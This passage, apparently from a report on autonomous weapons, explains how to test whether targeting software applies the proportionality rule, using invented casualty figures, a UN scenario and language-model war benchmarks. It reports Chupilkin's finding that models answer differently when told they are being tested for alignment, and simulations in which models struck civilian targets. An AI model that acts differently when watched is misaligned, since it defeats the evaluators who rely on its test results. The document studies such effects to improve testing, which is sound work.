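A simpler option is the system card, a report that AI companies publish with a new model to describe how they tested it and what risks they found. A defence supplier could write one for the parts of a weapon that stay opaque. An entry might read, "Harm estimates were within one death of the true number in 90 per cent of daytime trials; no trials were run at dusk." That would help a buyer's reviewers set conditions. But a card describes a product at release, while a commander may set the minimum months later, on the morning of an attack. An army would therefore need the card for the supplier's evidence and something like the register for its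 own decisions. Neither would contain a table of trades unless the reviewers demanded one.

A state may not want to publish the whole file. An enemy who knew that an objective worth 100 points could justify five deaths would know how many civilians to keep beside it, so armies have a reason to keep p secret. That reason doesn't apply to the list of kinds of harm that the software ignores, or to the rank of the officer who may change a limit. Human Rights Watch wants states to explain in their military doctrine how they will keep protecting civilians when they use AI, and states could publish these parts of the file there. International guidance may follow in a manual on the international law of AI in warfare, a project that runs until 2027. Völkerrechtsblog's profile *Jonathan Kwik* lists the researcher among the manual's drafters.

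## Testing the encoding against cases

A review file sets out the rule an army meant to install. Engineers still have to check that the aircraft applies it, even though close cases have no agreed answers. Software testers in other fields also work without known answers, and one solution is to check how a program's answers relate to each other. For example, a tester may not know the shortest walk between two addresses, but does know that closing a footpath can't make it shorter.

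### Tests of direction

Two relations of this kind follow from the proportionality rule. Adding expected harm while the advantage stays the same must never make the software permit an attack it had forbidden, and adding advantage while the harm stays the same must never make it forbid an attack it had permitted. A tester can check both without knowing where the limit should be.

Suppose a programmer reverses the inequality, so that the software permits an attack when the harm is at least p × advantage. With p at 0.05, the software forbids option A, which has 100 points of advantage and 4 expected deaths. When the tester raises the expected deaths to 6, the software permits A, which reveals the mistake.

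Testers need both relations because some errors violate only one. The formula published for the Amsterdam model in 2023 satisfies the first relation, since extra deaths only make an attack harder to approve, but it violates the second, because it permits option B at 80 points and forbids it at 120. If someone reversed the formula's inequality, the software would forbid B with 1 expected death and permit it with 2, and only a test of the first relation would detect the error.

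The tester has to change one attack and check the verdict on that same attack. Under the four steps in the review file, raising B's expected deaths from 1 to 3.5 makes the aircraft switch to A, the larger munition. This is correct, because A now scores 20 points more than B with only half an expected death more.

Reordering the list of options shouldn't change the choice, but it does under the 2022 formula that Kwik and colleagues wrote for choosing between similar objectives. They also note that software can skip the proportionality and minimisation tests where a weapon operates only among military targets. A tester could add a fishing boat to such an area and check that the software resumes the tests.

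A mathematician can prove that a relation holds for every number put into a short formula. Testers of a learned network can only try examples, such as adding people to a simulated street and checking that the harm estimate rises.

A machine that never fires would pass both tests of direction. So would one with p set at 5, even though it would permit 500 deaths for option A. Testers therefore also need cases with undisputed answers, such as the NATO bombing committee's examples of the refugee camp and the ammunition dump.

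### Boundaries, gaps and small changes

Programming mistakes often appear exactly at a limit. At 100 points and a p of 0.05, a tester would try 4.99, 5 and 5.01 expected deaths. Since p is the largest lawful ratio, the software should permit 5. If it forbids 5, the programmer has probably written "less than" instead of "at most". That mistake blocks one borderline attack, but a similar one in the commander's minimum can cause more deaths. If the minimum is 80 points and the software requires more than 80, it rejects B and uses the larger munition.

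Testers should also delete information about civilians, which must never make the software permit an attack it had forbidden. If B's harm estimate is missing, the aircraft should look again, ask a person or hold fire, and must not treat the blank as zero. If one camera shows 2 people and another shows 12, testers should check that the software doesn't simply use the lower figure.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on data degraded in this way. The researchers wrote 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945, then removed some of the sentences or replaced facts with conflicting reports. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine, scored 0.84 out of 1 for tactical decisions with full information. Its score fell to 0.74 with 40 per cent of the sentences missing and to 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. Contradictions lowered the score more, to 0.48 at the 40 per cent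 level. The models seldom became more cautious. When given troop numbers but not how close civilians were, they often just compared the numbers. The score covers choice of target, allocation of forces, timing and protection of one's own troops, so an army would have to measure separately how often missing data leads to unlawful attacks.

As with the commander's settings, testers should change several estimates at once. With p at 0.05, A still passes if its expected deaths rise by 15 per cent to 4.6, or if its advantage falls by 10 per cent to 90 points. If both happen, the ratio is 0.051 and A fails. If a verdict changes within the estimates' margin of error, the software isn't necessarily wrong, but a person should probably decide.

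### Comparing the machine with a panel

An army can also ask a panel of lawyers and officers to judge the same cases as the machine. The panel should see easy cases, close ones and pairs that differ in a single fact. It should see proposed strikes that commanders refused as well as those they carried out, without being told how any of them ended. To test p, the army should give the panel a fixed score for the advantage. People other than the developers should choose the cases and keep some of them secret, or engineers may adjust the software to fit them.

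Experiments have shown that experts disagree widely about what harm is excessive. If a test of proportionality left out the cases that divide them, it would lose the close cases and make the machine look better than it is. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a set of multiple-choice questions for language models, leaves out items on which annotators disagreed, which makes sense for testing knowledge of written rules.

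It is better to keep the experts' vote counts than only the majority verdict. If 19 of 20 experts call an attack excessive and the machine permits it, the machine has probably failed. If they split 11 to 9, agreeing with the majority means little, because another 20 experts from the same group could easily split the other way. The tester can still check whether the machine handles such close cases consistently and whether it refers them to a person.

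A single agreement score does not show this difference. Two machines might each match the expert panel's majority in 90 of 100 cases, but one differs on ten cases that split the panel almost evenly, while the other permits ten attacks that every expert rejected.

Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the machine acts lawfully. A panel from one army may share that army's habits. The law asks what a reasonable commander could have concluded, so in a close case the minority's answer may be lawful too. Majorities can also contradict themselves, as in this invented vote:

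| | Is the harm within the limit? | Has the attacker taken all feasible precautions? | Is the attack lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second expert | Yes | No | No |
| Third expert | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A machine that followed the majority on each legal question would carry out an attack that most of the panel considers unlawful.

Experts can instead write a checklist for judging the machine's answers. For *WARBENCH*, three military law experts broke legal principles into checklists, which language models used to grade other models' plans. On a sample of 27 scenarios, the grading models agreed with human experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average with the checklists and 71.1 per cent without them. The experts still have to settle the legal disagreement when they write the checklist. The sample is also small, so the best graders'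 score of 25 out of 27 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76 to 99 per cent.

### A convoy at a canal bridge

In June 2026, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a collection of cases that an army could use for such tests. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes 29 situations on land, at sea and in the air in a war between two fictional states, Alpha and Beta. Another volume covers a war between Alpha and an armed group. Each scenario has a story, a mission, a list of targets and several ways of using an autonomous weapon. It also has variables, such as civilian traffic or sensor quality, each in a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. Legal questions follow, but the compendium doesn't include answers.

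The scenarios leave out particular weapons, military doctrine and rules of engagement, so that each state can add its own. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest an exercise in eight steps: set an aim, choose a scenario, fix the starting conditions, pick a use for the weapon, analyse it, change the variables, compare the results and record the findings. A facilitator records every change to the original scenario and summarises where participants agree and disagree, normally without naming who held which view.

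In scenario Land-102, Alpha wants to destroy a Beta supply convoy before it reaches its distribution point. The convoy has two military trucks, two armoured vehicles and an unknown number of commercial lorries. One of the lorries carries special munitions or air-defence parts, but Alpha doesn't know which. Civilian vehicles use the same road. Alpha plans to attack near a canal bridge, before the convoy disperses into a more populated area, but thickening cloud will soon make it harder to see. Alpha may attack only positively identified military objectives in the convoy.

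The compendium gives no figures, so the following ones are invented. Suppose each of the four military vehicles is worth 15 points, for a total of 60. With p at 0.05, the attack may cause up to 3 expected deaths:

| Version | Advantage | Expected deaths | Deaths allowed | Software's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light civilian traffic | 60 | 0.2 | 3 | Permits |
| Civilian cars among the convoy | 60 | 4 | 3 | Forbids |
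| Equal chance of either | 60 | 2.1 | 3 | Permits |
| Civilian cars, and jamming that makes both trucks appear twice | 90 | 4 | 4.5 | Permits |

The first two rows pass the test of direction. The last row shows a fault that is visible without an opinion about p. The vehicles and people on the road are the same as in the second row, but the attack has become permissible only because the software counted two trucks twice. The compendium lists duplicate tracking points as a possible effect of enemy jamming.

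The strike in the third row is acceptable on average, but it would exceed the limit half the time. One of the compendium's questions is whether the weapon can confirm the proportionality assessment immediately before the strike. The aircraft should look at the bridge again before releasing its weapon if it can, and it would then hold fire in half of these cases.

The lorry with the special cargo tests a different rule, that the target must be positively identified. Suppose there are three similar lorries, and destroying the right one is worth 150 points. Attacking one at random has an anticipated advantage of 50 points, which allows 2.5 deaths. If each of the other two has one civilian driver, and an attack would also kill 0.5 bystanders on average, the expected harm is about 1.2 deaths, so the attack passes the proportionality test. But whichever lorry the aircraft picks is probably the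 wrong one, so the target isn't positively identified. The software has to reject this attack before it calculates a ratio.

The compendium also includes a question about harm to the bridge. The software in the review file has no variable for damage to civilian objects, so a tester who adds the bridge's collapse to the scenario will see no change in the harm score.

Another test is to compare the advantage of destroying the convoy with that of denying it the road. Suppose Alpha could block an empty stretch of the road, with an advantage of 55 points and 0.1 expected deaths. Under the file's tolerance of 10 points, the software should choose this over the attack at the bridge. It can do so only if the option is on its list, and a person would first have to widen the mission, which covers only the convoy.

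### Benchmarks for language models

Drinkall's simulated crises in *Red Lines and Grey Zones* also show which targets language models choose. Each crisis lasted 14 turns, with one model playing all six countries. Each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds hit military targets, five hit targets with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges, and five hit civilian targets, such as hospitals. Each model played 30 crises, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

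Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets, and recorded both the average expected deaths per strike on these targets and the worst strike in each crisis. The strike counts were:

| Model | Civilian strikes per crisis (95% interval) | Crises with a civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | About two-thirds | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | About one-third | 16.8 |
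| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | About one-sixth | 14.8 |

Only LLaMA and Gemini showed a statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes. The region had no clear effect on that number.

Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged the models to attack. The expected deaths are rough, because each figure is the average of three historical incidents. There were also no human players for comparison. The strikes have no score for military advantage, so we can't tell whether the deaths from hitting a bridge were excessive. The average-harm measure can also fall when total expected deaths rise. A model that strikes one railway station, at 30 expected deaths, averages 30 per strike. If it also strikes four bridges, at 5 expected deaths each, the total rises to 50 and the average falls to 10.

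The benchmark *ARMOR 2025* has 519 questions based on American military rules, and the best of 21 models averaged 95.4 per cent. One question describes a target whose destruction would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer restates the proportionality rule, so a model could answer correctly without being able to tell whether 15 casualties are excessive.

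*WARBENCH* requires models to write a plan of action, which is closer to the real task. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 per cent of the situations where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, in 31 per cent. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total. Asking models to reason first raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points among the five models that could. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro were also graders, so they helped to judge their own plans. Newer models have since replaced them.

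A model that has to run on an aircraft's own computer may need to be compressed, which engineers can do by storing its numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B this way, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. An army therefore has to test the compressed version it will deploy.

Models may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, from 0 to 100. The prompts covered every combination of high and low values for five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half of the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence lowered the average answer from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's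 average fell.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. This was mainly because the chance of success counted for less, and there was only weak evidence that civilian victims counted for more. Although the experiment concerned the decision to start a war, and the models saw only "high" or "low" instead of numbers, it gives testers a reason to run the same cases with and without signs of a test.

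Chupilkin's design varied five facts independently, so the answers show how much each one counted. An army could also use this design to study trade-offs, by varying numerical values for expected deaths and military advantage and estimating the weight w that a model applies without stating it.

### What a run without failures can prove

Suppose the aircraft makes the wrong decision in 1 per cent of situations. The chance that it gets through 300 independent trials without a failure is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. If testers see no failures in 300 trials, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent would still mean about 20 wrong decisions in 2,000. Testers can estimate the upper limit for other failure-free runs by dividing 3 by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about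 3,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation requires trials in which everyone can recognise a failure, such as a broken relation or a wrong verdict in an undisputed case. It can't give a failure rate for close cases, because nobody knows which verdicts to count as failures.

The trials must also be independent. If testers make 300 videos by changing the light and camera angle in ten street scenes, and failures depend on the layout of the street, they have only ten independent trials. Having no failures in ten trials shows only that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent.

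Repeated attempts also make a clean result weaker evidence. A version that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If engineers test 20 such versions, each on a new set of 300 trials, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent. If they fix a fault and run the same 300 cases again, a clean result shows mainly that they have fixed those cases, so they need new cases to estimate the failure rate.

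Finally, the result applies only to situations like those in the trials. If every trial took place in daylight, 300 successes don't show how the aircraft performs at dusk. If a tenth of missions take place at dusk and the aircraft fails in half of those, its overall failure rate is at least 5 per cent. The enemy can also change how common a situation is. For example, jamming that produces duplicate vehicles might affect one trial in 100 but half the strikes in a war.
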